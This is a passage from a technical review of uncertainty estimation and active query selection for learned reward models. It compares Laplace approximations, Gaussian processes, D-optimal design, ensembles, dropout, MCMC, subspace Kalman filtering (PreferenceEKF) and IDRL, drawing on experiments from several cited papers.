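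The shortfall can differ from pair to pair, which can change how the pairs rank as queries. A uniform shortfall would leave the ranking unchanged. After the comparison along both features in the earlier example, the most useful next comparison is the one that separates the two features, $x = (1,-1)$. The table gives the variance of the predicted reward difference for that comparison and for a repeat of the first.

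| Version of the Hessian | Repeat, (1, 1) | New question, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Diagonal | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| First parameter only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full, with weights $p(1-p)$ dropped | 0.67 | 2.00 |

With the diagonal version or a single parameter, the learner cannot distinguish the two questions. In the extreme case for a last-layer approximation, two clips show different behaviour but have identical summed features. Their predicted reward difference has zero variance, so the learner would never select that pair for comparison.

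A fuller Hessian does not guarantee better estimates, because even the full Laplace approximation describes the posterior only locally. Daxberger and colleagues found that applying it only to the last layer of an already trained network typically worked better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to underfit. The last-layer version also added almost no overhead to training and prediction. Raha and colleagues suggest choosing the parameters whose changes affect the output most, wherever they are in the network, instead of using the last layer by default.

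The bottom row of the table shows a shortcut for when labels keep arriving. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty estimates for language-model reward models, the weights $p(1-p)$ force a full recomputation after each update because they depend on the current parameters. Without them, a new label simply adds $xx^\top$ to the matrix, and the learner can update the inverse directly:

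$$(H + xx^\top)^{-1} = H^{-1} - \frac{H^{-1}x\,x^\top H^{-1}}{1 + x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

This rank-one update takes on the order of $d^2$ operations instead of $d^3$, but it gives a comparison with an obvious answer the same weight as a close one. The unweighted matrix exaggerates the information by a factor of 4 even for a close pair, and by a factor of about 500 when the predicted probability of preferring one option is 99.8%. In the two-feature example, the first comparison would cut the variance to 0.5 instead of 0.8. A linear final layer with this unweighted matrix nevertheless had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most of the *RewardUQ* tests, although an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Those tests measured the quality of predictions but did not use them to choose queries.

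### Gaussian processes, where the questions set the cost

With a Gaussian process, the size of the Hessian doesn't depend on the number of model parameters. The process assigns a joint Gaussian distribution to the rewards of whole trajectories, and a kernel function sets the correlation between two rewards based on how similar the trajectories' features are. In their study of this approach, Bıyık and colleagues fixed the reward of one reference trajectory at zero because preferences don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. They still needed a Laplace approximation because yes-or-no answers make the exact posterior non-Gaussian. Expectation propagation is more accurate, but they chose Laplace because it is faster.

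After $N$ queries there are $2N$ compared trajectories, so the prior covariance $K$ is a $2N \times 2N$ matrix. The posterior covariance of their rewards is

$$(K^{-1} + W)^{-1},$$

where $W$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the rewards themselves. The cost grows with the cube of the number of queries: about 8 million operations at 100 queries, 8 billion at 1,000 and 8 trillion at 10,000. A 512-parameter final layer takes 130 million operations to invert however many labels there are, so by this count the Gaussian process is cheaper up to 256 queries and dearer afterwards.

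The approach works well for small budgets. Bıyık and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a score that only the person knew. The robot could vary its shot's speed and angle. After 15 actively chosen questions, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of people's answers to five random test questions each, compared with 62% after 15 random questions. On a nine-point scale, people rated the final shot 6.9 on average with active questions and 5.1 with random ones. With a linear reward and its own active questions, accuracy was only 62% and the average rating was 3.4, because a linear function of speed and angle always peaks at an edge of the robot's range and so can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

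Active questions also outperformed random ones in two simulated tasks, over five runs each, but that result depended on the test set. Most randomly generated trajectories were dull, such as a car creeping back and forth, so the researchers tested on a deliberately varied set. They note that random questions could look just as good or better on a very large test set full of dull trajectories. The method also needs a short list of informative features, because Gaussian processes take more computation and become harder to fit as the number of features grows.

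### A last-layer Hessian in use

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, set out to combine the selective questioning of Gaussian-process methods with neural reward models that can handle larger problems. They train the reward model as usual, then compute the exact Hessian for the final layer alone, which has about 512 parameters in their language-model test. Each query then takes three steps:

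1. The learner gathers a set of candidates, such as several responses to the same prompt.
2. It draws scores from the Laplace posterior and takes the candidate with the highest sampled score. This is Thompson sampling, in which a candidate gets picked about as often as it is likely to be the best.
3. It chooses a rival for that candidate by a mixture of two scores.

One score is higher for rivals that the model already rates highly, and the other is higher for rivals whose predicted chance of winning has more variance under the posterior. The second is the disagreement score, computed from Laplace samples instead of an ensemble. The learner puts both scores on a common scale and adds them, with weight $\alpha$ on the first and $1-\alpha$ on the second, so at $\alpha = 1$ it only compares strong candidates with each other.

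The researchers first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose minimum lies in a long, curved valley. The learner has to find the minimum using only comparisons between points. The baseline was preferential Bayesian optimisation, which also searches using comparisons, but with a Gaussian process. Each run could take up to ten hours on one machine with 13 GB of memory and a graphics processor.

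| Dimensions | Runs | New method | Gaussian-process baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Used its full query budget; final error 44% lower on average | About 850 queries in ten hours |
| 5 | 5 | Matched the baseline's final error 200 queries sooner, with 20% of the budget | Slower to converge |
| 10 | 3 | Completed all 4,000 queries | Ran out of memory after 650 queries |
| 50 | 3 | Still improving after ten hours, budget unfinished | Not feasible |

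Cercola and colleagues attribute the baseline's slowness to its cubic scaling, but this seems to be only part of the reason. At double precision, the matrix for 650 queries takes up about 14 MB, a thousandth of the machine's memory. The baseline processed 850 queries in ten hours, or one every 42 seconds on average, while a matrix of that size takes around a second to invert. Most of the time and memory probably went on other parts of the implementation, such as repeated fitting or the search for the next pair. A better-engineered Gaussian process might have handled many more queries.

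The comparison also changes both the reward model and the way of choosing questions. Without a run in which the neural network received random pairs, we can't tell how much the Hessian contributed. The best evidence on this is a series of 38 runs in two dimensions with different values of $\alpha$. The learner needed the fewest queries at $\alpha = 0.5$, so some weight on uncertainty helped in that problem.

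The second test used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, both to write responses and as the basis of the reward model. Another reward model, PairRM, judged the responses in place of a human. For each prompt, the baseline queried a preference between two randomly sampled responses. The learners updated their reward models every 200 queries, and the researchers measured how often each model predicted the preferred response on unseen prompts.

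| Method | 1,400 queries (mean of 3 runs) | 3,500 queries (1 run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha = 0$ (uncertainty only) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| $\alpha = 1$ (strong rivals only) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version of the method beat randomly chosen pairs at both budgets, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its size is much less certain, because the best setting led by 3.6 percentage points and the baseline's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.2. The baseline's accuracy also fell with 2,100 more labels, so differences of a point or two between single runs mean little. All the scores are low for a test in which guessing gets 50%.

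The largest gain came at $\alpha = 1$, where the variance score does not affect the choice of rival. In that setting the Hessian matters mainly because it affects how the first response is sampled, and much of the benefit may come from comparing good responses with each other. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less valuable once the reward model is accurate enough. But the variance estimate may also have missed much of what the model had yet to learn, because training adjusted about 6 million parameters while the Hessian covered only the final layer. They did not test whether the better reward models produced better policies, and no people took part in the experiments.

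A smaller study found the opposite effect. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, applied a Laplace approximation to a preference network with layers of 50 units. The network's estimates of a simulated expert's preferences helped guide a search for the best point of several test functions. In every case, the search did worse when the learner chose comparisons by information gain than when it chose them at random. Information gain favours comparisons that reveal the most about the expert's preferences in general, but the search only required information about the most promising points.

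### Choosing by determinant

D-optimal design, which statisticians developed for planning experiments, uses the Hessian directly as an acquisition function. Under a Gaussian posterior, the volume of the region of plausible parameters is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so the method picks the question that increases the determinant most. With $w = p(1-p)$, a new comparison changes it to

$$\det(H + w\,xx^\top) = \det H \cdot (1 + w\,x^\top H^{-1}x).$$

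In the two-feature example, the determinant is 1.25 after the comparison along the first feature. Repeating that comparison would raise it to 1.5, and a comparison along the second feature would raise it to 1.56.

The entropy of the Gaussian falls by $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + w\,x^\top H^{-1}x)$ bits. This is nearly identical to the information gain when the variance $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is small, but too high when the variance is large. For a variance of 100 and $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 2.35 bits, although a choice between two clips can provide at most one bit.

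Choosing a whole set of questions this way can itself take a lot of computation. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) extends D-optimal design to questions in which a person ranks several items from a longer list, and identifies solving the design problem as the main new difficulty. With 100 items and four per question, there are 3.9 million possible questions.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to online learning, where the learner must also produce the trajectories it asks about. Searching for the policy whose behaviour would be most informative is intractable in general, even when the learner knows exactly how the environment works. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had avoided this search by drawing two reward functions from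 a posterior, finding the best policy for each and asking a person to compare the results. They proved that their method's average loss approaches zero over time, which they believed was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

The newer method also samples rewards. It fits the reward weights to the labels, draws a random variation from a Gaussian around them, and has a standard reinforcement learning algorithm find a good policy for the sampled reward. It then runs that policy and a reference policy to obtain a pair of trajectories. In the simplest version, the judge compares every pair. The more economical version works in batches:

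1. The learner keeps collecting pairs, without asking anything, until they would together raise the determinant by a set factor. The experiments used a factor of two.
2. It goes through the batch greedily, each time choosing the pair that raises the determinant most.
3. It stops choosing once the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair would have given.
4. The judge answers the chosen questions, in parallel if there are several judges, and the learner fits the reward again.

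Schlaginhaufen and colleagues omit the weights $p(1-p)$ from the Hessian so that they can apply rank-one updates. The weighted Hessian would give tighter estimates of the reward, but in earlier work this advantage did not carry over to the final guarantee. Without the weights, the matrix does not account for how predictable an answer is. Suppose the estimated weight of the first feature is 2 with variance 1, and two segments differ by 5 units of that feature. Comparing them would increase the unweighted determinant by a factor of 26. But the model already assigns one answer a probability of 99.995%, so the weighted determinant would grow by only about 0.1%.

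The guarantee concerns regret, the return that the learner loses by running its own policies instead of the best one, added up over $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T\, \log^3(dT/\delta)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring the logarithm, the average loss per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by about 2.8. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. It is about 150 if the summed rewards of two trajectories can differ by 5, and it grows exponentially with that difference, because answers to very uneven comparisons carry so little information. A variant that only explores during training has a matching guarantee for its final policy.

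Batching and selection change the regret bound only by a constant factor, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of $T$. However, the proof does not guarantee fewer questions, because in the worst case any method with regret of this order needs a number of comparisons proportional to $T$. The results assume that the reward is linear in known features, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reinforcement learning algorithm reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

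The experiments used one simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a simulated teacher and ten runs per method. Thirty rounds of five pairs each gave at most 150 comparisons. All the versions performed nearly as well as a policy trained on 4.9 million values of the true reward. The version with D-optimal selection performed best and asked significantly fewer questions than the others. All 30 rounds took just under three minutes on a single desktop machine. The other versions asked about every pair they collected, so some of the saving may only mean that the task needed fewer labels, and a random subset of the same size might have achieved part of it.

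## How do ensembles, dropout, sampling and filtering compare with Laplace in cost and accuracy?

A learner can also obtain a range of plausible reward models without computing a Hessian. It can train several networks, randomly switch off parts of a single network, sample many sets of weights for the final layer, or update a running estimate after each label. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they repeat for each new label.

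### Several networks, or several heads

An ensemble consists of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the reward and to differ elsewhere. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown found that different random seeds alone made the models diverse enough. Some researchers also give each model its own random resample of the labels. The models can settle in different minima of the loss, while a Laplace approximation covers only the area around one minimum.

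Each network in an ensemble supplies only one sample, so a hundred samples require training a hundred networks. After every new label, the learner has to retrain all of them on the whole set of labels. Training on the newest label alone would be much faster, but networks trained that way tend to stop fitting earlier examples, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

An ensemble needs less computation and memory when its members share most of the network. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pretrained language model turns each response into a list of features, and several small networks, called heads, turn the features into rewards. Only the heads change as labels arrive, so the learner can compute the features once and store them. In Zhou and Biyik's work with camera images, the image encoder had about 11 million parameters and the reward head about 197,000. Five complete networks would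 have 57 million parameters, while one encoder with five heads would have 12 million. However, the heads' predictions can't differ over anything that the shared features leave out, a weakness shared by last-layer Laplace.

*RewardUQ* adds two penalties to the training loss of such heads. One pulls each head's parameters towards their random starting values instead of zero, which keeps the heads different where the labels don't constrain them. The other pulls the average of the two rewards in each labelled pair towards zero. Without this second penalty, one head might give two responses rewards of 1 and 0 while another gives them 101 and 100. Both heads predict the same preference, but the standard deviation of their rewards would be large and could be mistaken for uncertainty about the preference.

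### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. To estimate uncertainty, the learner keeps doing this when it makes predictions, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different reward. One trained network can therefore produce any number of samples. After a new label, the learner still has to train on all the labels, but it trains only one network.

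The spread of these samples may have little to do with what the learner doesn't know. Take the linear reward from the Laplace example, switch off each feature with probability 0.3, and scale up the remaining features to compensate. The predicted difference in reward then has variance

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\sum_j \theta_j^2 x_j^2.$$

The labels affect dropout's variance only through the fitted weights, so the variance doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. After one comparison along the first feature, the fitted weights were 0.40 and 0. Dropout gives a variance of 0.07 for repeating that comparison and zero for a comparison along the second feature, because switching off a feature with no weight changes nothing. A learner that picks the query with the highest variance would therefore repeat the first comparison, although it has no data on the second feature. Neural networks start with non-zero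 weights, so the problem is less severe in practice, but Zhou and Biyik cite earlier findings that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

### Sampling the final layer

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by moving through the possible parameter settings. In the simplest version, the learner proposes a small random change and accepts it if the new setting is more probable given the labels. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability equal to the new setting's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The learner needs only these ratios, so it never has to compute the integral that makes the exact posterior intractable.

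MCMC doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian. If a judge has always preferred the segment with more of some feature, the labels rule out strongly negative weights for that feature but hardly limit large positive ones. MCMC samples reproduce this lopsided distribution, while a Laplace approximation is always symmetric.

A chain needs many steps, and more when there are many parameters, so researchers usually sample only the final layer. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), the reward is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained network. The learner adds up the features of each trajectory in advance, so the steps of the chain need no passes through the network, and the researchers could run 200,000 of them. But each new label changes the posterior, so the learner has to run the chain again. Zhou and Biyik used a more efficient sampler,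 which took 20 steps to adjust to each new label and then 500 more to collect samples.

### Filtering in a subspace

A Kalman filter keeps a Gaussian estimate of hidden quantities, such as the position of a moving object, and corrects it with each new measurement. Here the hidden quantities are the reward model's parameters and the measurements are the judge's answers. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles non-linear models by replacing them with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate.

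Filtering over all of a network's parameters would need a covariance matrix as large as the Hessian. Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021) avoided this in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* by filtering in a low-dimensional subspace, which let them handle networks with about a million parameters. They worked on contextual bandit problems, in which a program chooses one action in each situation, such as which item to recommend, and sees only that action's reward.

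Zhou and Biyik adapted the idea to preferences and called the result PreferenceEKF. They describe every network that the filter can consider as

$$\theta = Az + \theta_*,$$

where $z$ is a list of 200 numbers, $\theta_*$ is a trained starting network and $A$ is a fixed matrix that translates changes in $z$ into changes in the network's parameters. To find $A$, the learner trains a network on eight labelled pairs for 420 steps and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A singular value decomposition then extracts the main directions in which the parameters moved.

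The filter stores a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for $z$. For a new comparison, let $p$ be the predicted chance that the judge prefers A, and let $h$ be the gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$. The update is

$$S = h^\top \Sigma h + v, \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma h}{S},$$

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - S\,KK^\top.$$

$S$ is the predicted variance of the answer, which combines uncertainty about the parameters with a fixed allowance $v$ for noise. The vector $K$, the Kalman gain, determines how far each number in $z$ moves when the answer differs from the prediction. Before each update, the filter adds 0.0001 to every variance so that new answers can still change $z$.

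This calculation does not use earlier labels because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ already summarise them. With eight initial labels and 60 queries, a method that goes through all its labels once after each answer processes 2,310 labels in total. The filter processes 60, or 300 with the five rounds of re-linearisation that Zhou and Biyik used. For the small network in the Laplace section, $A$ and $\Sigma$ together have 1.2 million entries, compared with 31 million in a covariance matrix for the whole network.

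The filter is closely related to the Laplace approximation. For a linear reward, each answer adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the Laplace precision matrix and $p^2(1-p)^2\,xx^\top/v$ to the filter's. These terms are equal if $v = p(1-p)$, the true variance of a yes-or-no answer, but Zhou and Biyik fix $v$ at 0.07. For an evenly matched pair, the factor in front of $xx^\top$ is then 0.89 instead of 0.25, so the filter's uncertainty shrinks too much. For a pair where one answer is predicted with 99% probability, the factor is 0.0014 instead of 0.0099. In the two-feature example, one answer would move the filter's estimate of the first weight to 0.94 and reduce its variance to 0.53, compared with 0.40 and 0.81 under Laplace.

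Zhou and Biyik found performance sensitive to all of the noise settings. If the initial variance is too large or $v$ too small, the filter overfits, and its predictions improve for a few queries and then steadily get worse. The filter also cannot revisit an old answer if its linear approximation was poor at the time, and it does not represent uncertainty about changes to the network outside the subspace.

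### Runtimes on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with the other methods on 12 D4RL tasks involving simulated locomotion, maze navigation and a robot hand twirling a pen. After eight initial labels, each learner chose 60 more pairs one at a time by information gain from a pool of 150,000. The simulated judge mislabeled roughly 5 to 15% of pairs. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units. The ensemble had five networks, and the other methods drew 100 samples each. Every method ran with 12 random seeds per task, once with actively chosen queries and once with random ones.

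| Method | Active queries (minutes) | Random queries (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace filtering | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Full-network Laplace | 354.6 | 354.1 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 780.2 | 571.5 |

Filtering was also faster than dropout and roughly five times as fast as the ensemble, which therefore took about an hour. Averaged over 60 queries, the active runs took about 12 seconds per query with filtering, six minutes with Laplace and 13 minutes with MCMC. With any of these three methods, a judge who answers within a few seconds would spend most of the time waiting.

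Scoring the pool accounted for little of this time. Active queries added half a minute to the Laplace runs, which is within the margin of error, and about two minutes to the filtering runs. The random runs took nearly as long because they also updated the posterior after every answer, to measure the quality of its predictions. In practice, a learner that asks random questions can skip these updates and train a single reward model at the end.

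Laplace's six-hour runtime probably reflects the software as much as the method. Inverting a Hessian of this size takes a fraction of a second, so 60 inversions can't explain six hours. Retraining probably doesn't explain it either, since the ensemble repeatedly retrained five networks in about an hour. Most of the time must have gone into building the Hessian and drawing samples, which a different implementation might do much faster. Zhou and Biyik also applied Laplace to the whole network. A last-layer version would have had only 65 parameters, making its Hessian trivial to invert.

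Updating after every answer also favours filtering. If the other learners chose queries in batches of ten, they would repeat their compute-heavy steps six times instead of 60, but they would choose some queries using slightly outdated information.

### Accuracy, and how much active choice added

Zhou and Biyik measured accuracy by the average log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out labels, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the judge's actual answers. They then took the normalised area under each learning curve, which counts both early improvement and the final result. The table combines their mean differences and sets active filtering to zero. The p-value is from a one-sided test of whether active queries beat random ones.

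| Method | Active | Random | Gain from active choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filtering | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Last-layer MCMC | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Full-network Laplace | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing queries actively clearly helped the ensemble, helped Laplace and MCMC less, and did not help dropout. Filtering was the most accurate method overall, but active queries gave it no significant gain over random ones. It was significantly more accurate than the active ensemble, dropout and Laplace (p < 0.001 for each), but not significantly more accurate than active MCMC (p = 0.064).

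Filtering with random queries still scored higher than the ensemble with active ones, so how the reward model was fitted mattered more than which queries were chosen. Part of the lead existed before the first query. Zhou and Biyik note that PreferenceEKF often predicted much better than the other methods after only the eight initial labels, and suggest that methods using ordinary gradient descent had overfitted those labels. *RewardUQ* similarly found that the size and initialisation of language-model reward models affected performance more than other design choices.

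Last-layer MCMC performed strongly, which suggests that uncertainty about the final layer may be enough on tasks like these. A last-layer Laplace approximation would estimate the same posterior with a Gaussian, with a small fraction of the compute. The study did not include this method, although it is the most obvious Hessian-based alternative to filtering.

The results also depended on the acquisition function. With disagreement or predictive entropy instead of information gain, filtering and MCMC remained the most accurate methods, but neither did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik computed disagreement by converting each sampled model's prediction to a binary choice between the two segments and taking the variance of those choices. This discards the predicted probabilities, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 count as complete disagreement, which may explain some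 of the weaker results.

### Equal samples and equal computation

The ensemble might have done worse only because it had five models instead of 100 samples. When Zhou and Biyik gave every method five models or samples, filtering still came first across the 12 tasks. A smaller experiment with three seeds varied the number of models. A useful baseline for its final log-likelihoods is −0.69, the score for predicting 50% every time.

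| Models or samples | Filtering | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |
| 150 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

Filtering needed only five samples to do well. The ensemble came close with 100 networks, so having too few networks seems to explain much of its deficit at smaller sizes. Dropout was usually worse than guessing 50%, which means it made confident predictions that were wrong.

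In this experiment, filtering's runtime also grew more slowly than that of the other methods as the researchers added samples or enlarged the network. To avoid running out of memory, they used CPUs and trained the ensemble's networks one after another. Training the networks in parallel would narrow the runtime gap between the ensemble and filtering, as long as the hardware had enough memory.

In another test, Zhou and Biyik cut the number of training steps after each answer until the other methods used the same amount of computation as the filter. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace then failed to learn the preferences at all. MCMC still learned them, but filtering remained the fastest.

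PreferenceEKF also works without initial labels. The learner can instead choose the directions in $A$ at random, and filtering still outperformed the other methods in that setting.

### Calibration

If a model is well calibrated, the judge agrees with about 80% of the predictions the model makes with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into groups by confidence, ten here, and comparing the average confidence in each group with the proportion that were correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it also improves when correct predictions are further from 50%.

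Zhou and Biyik computed calibration error and Brier score on one walking task with three seeds. Filtering had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble. Diagrams covering all 12 tasks also showed that filtering and MCMC were the best calibrated. However, these measures evaluate the averaged prediction, while a learner chooses queries by the differences between sampled models.

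### Human labels, robots and final policies

When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated judge with stored labels from many people, no method predicted the labels well, and the advantage of active queries over random ones disappeared. They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single Gaussian over reward models can't represent. That explanation is plausible but untested, and other differences between people and a simulated judge could also explain the result.

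Filtering and MCMC did best on three tasks using recordings of real robot arms, where each label favoured a successful attempt over a failed one. On three tasks with camera images, filtering only matched the ensemble, and dropout did worse. The learner adjusted the image encoder using 150 initial labels, then froze it and applied filtering only to the reward head. Zhou and Biyik left Laplace and MCMC out of the image tests because both methods would have needed too much computation.

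PreferenceEKF saved computing time and predicted preferences more accurately, as measured by log-likelihood, but all the methods led to similar final policies in the main tasks. Zhou and Biyik trained these policies with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. On average, the policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

D4RL scores may be too insensitive to show such differences. Shin and colleagues had already trained policies on D4RL data with every reward replaced by the average, which removes all information about the task. On one hopping dataset, the policy trained this way had a return of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the policy trained on the true rewards. Many of these datasets contain mostly competent behaviour, so an offline algorithm can do well by imitating it.

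### An earlier comparison of ensembles and dropout

In 2023, Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout in a method called offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL). They used either an ensemble of seven networks or 30 dropout passes through one network, with dropout only in its last layer. For their main tests, they picked five D4RL tasks on which an uninformative reward clearly made the policy worse. The scores below are averages over three seeds, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

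| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

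Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks. Dropout beat them in only one of ten comparisons. Shin and colleagues concluded that ensemble disagreement was the best choice and that dropout often failed to match random selection.

But the dropout learner's reward models predicted preferences about as well as the ensemble learner's. After ten rounds of queries, average accuracy on held-out pairs from six tasks was 91.2% with ensemble disagreement, 90.9% with dropout disagreement and 86.1% with random queries. In the medium maze, choosing queries by dropout disagreement instead of at random raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, but the policy's score fell from 71.6 to 52.6. Dropout was much better at choosing queries here than in Zhou and Biyik's study. The two studies applied dropout differently and gave their learners different numbers of initial labels, and either difference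 could explain the discrepancy.

The ranking also depended on the algorithm that trained the policy. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. With conservative Q-learning, which learns to predict returns but keeps its estimates low for unfamiliar actions, ensemble disagreement scored worse than random queries in both mazes, with 54.8 against 87.0 in the small maze and 33.1 against 41.1 in the medium one.

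The number of initial labels also mattered. On the running task, ensemble disagreement helped most when the learner started with 50 random labels. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few for the networks' disagreements to be meaningful, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active queries.

They also tested the method with six people. Updating the ensemble's seven networks between questions took too long, so each person labelled 100 random pairs in advance and the learner chose 15 of them afterwards. The resulting policies had an average return of 117 with ensemble disagreement and 120 with random selection, compared with 135 for the true reward. With all 600 labels pooled, the two methods were practically equal. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to the small pools, since careful selection can only help if there are much better questions to find.

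## Should a query reduce uncertainty about the reward or about the best policy?

In Zhou and Biyik's tests, the most accurate reward models did not lead to clearly better policies. This may be because many errors in a reward model don't affect behaviour. If no good policy visits a state, its estimated reward only needs to be low enough that the learned policy avoids it. If every good policy visits a state equally often, its reward adds the same amount to all their returns, so it doesn't affect which of them is best.

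*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods. It can make only four moves, and walls block some paths, so only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Learning the whole reward function takes four ratings, one for each food, but the robot needs only two, for the apple and the corn, to choose the better route.

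Such irrelevant differences were common in a simulated driving task. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights and compared each with a driver's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting driving clustered around a few values because many different sets of weights produced the same path.

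### How IDRL chooses a query

A learner could ask whichever question reveals most about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues see two problems with this. There are usually far too many policies to keep a probability for each, and the learner might waste queries on telling apart two policies with almost the same return. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), therefore considers only a few policies and looks at the differences between their returns:

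1. The learner draws several plausible reward functions from its posterior.
2. It trains a policy for each of them. These are the candidate policies.
3. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. It asks the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
5. It updates the reward model with the answer and, from time to time, draws new rewards and updates the candidates.

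When the query budget runs out, the learner trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward.

Let $G(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$, which is uncertain because the reward is, and let $D$ be the answers so far. The third step is

$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\,\pi'}\; H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The fourth is

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y_q \mid D\big),$$

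where $I$ is the information gain and $y_q$ is the answer to query $q$. The formula uses the difference between the returns because a query can be informative about both returns without helping to choose between them. A rating of the cherry would do exactly that.

### Why a Gaussian posterior reduces this to variances

A policy's expected return is $f^\top r$, where $r$ lists the rewards of all the states and $f$ lists how often the policy is expected to visit each one. The expected returns of two policies therefore differ by $v^\top r$, where $v = f_1 - f_2$. If both policies are expected to visit a state equally often, its entry in $v$ is zero and its reward doesn't affect the difference.

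If the posterior over rewards is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the difference in return between two policies is also Gaussian, with variance $v^\top \Sigma v$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, which rises with the variance, so the most uncertain pair of policies is the one with the largest variance. The entropy before the answer is the same for every query, so the query that leaves the smallest variance has the highest information gain.

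Suppose the answer to a query measures a weighted sum of rewards, $c^\top r$, plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. The variance that remains afterwards is

$$v^\top \Sigma v - \frac{(v^\top \Sigma c)^2}{c^\top \Sigma c + s^2}.$$

The fraction is large when the answer correlates strongly with the difference in return. Information gain about the reward instead ranks these queries only by $c^\top \Sigma c$, the variance of the answer before noise.

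The two scores can disagree completely. In the food example, suppose the rewards are independent, with a variance of 4 for the cherry and 1 for each other food, and the noise has a variance of 1. The difference between the two routes then starts with a variance of 2.

| Query | Variance of the answer before noise | Variance left in the difference between routes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 4 | 2.00 |
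| Compare the cherry with the pear | 5 | 2.00 |
| Rate the apple | 1 | 1.50 |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 2 | 0.67 |

A learner that maximises information about the reward would compare the cherry with the pear, although the answer would not affect the route. IDRL would compare the apple with the corn.

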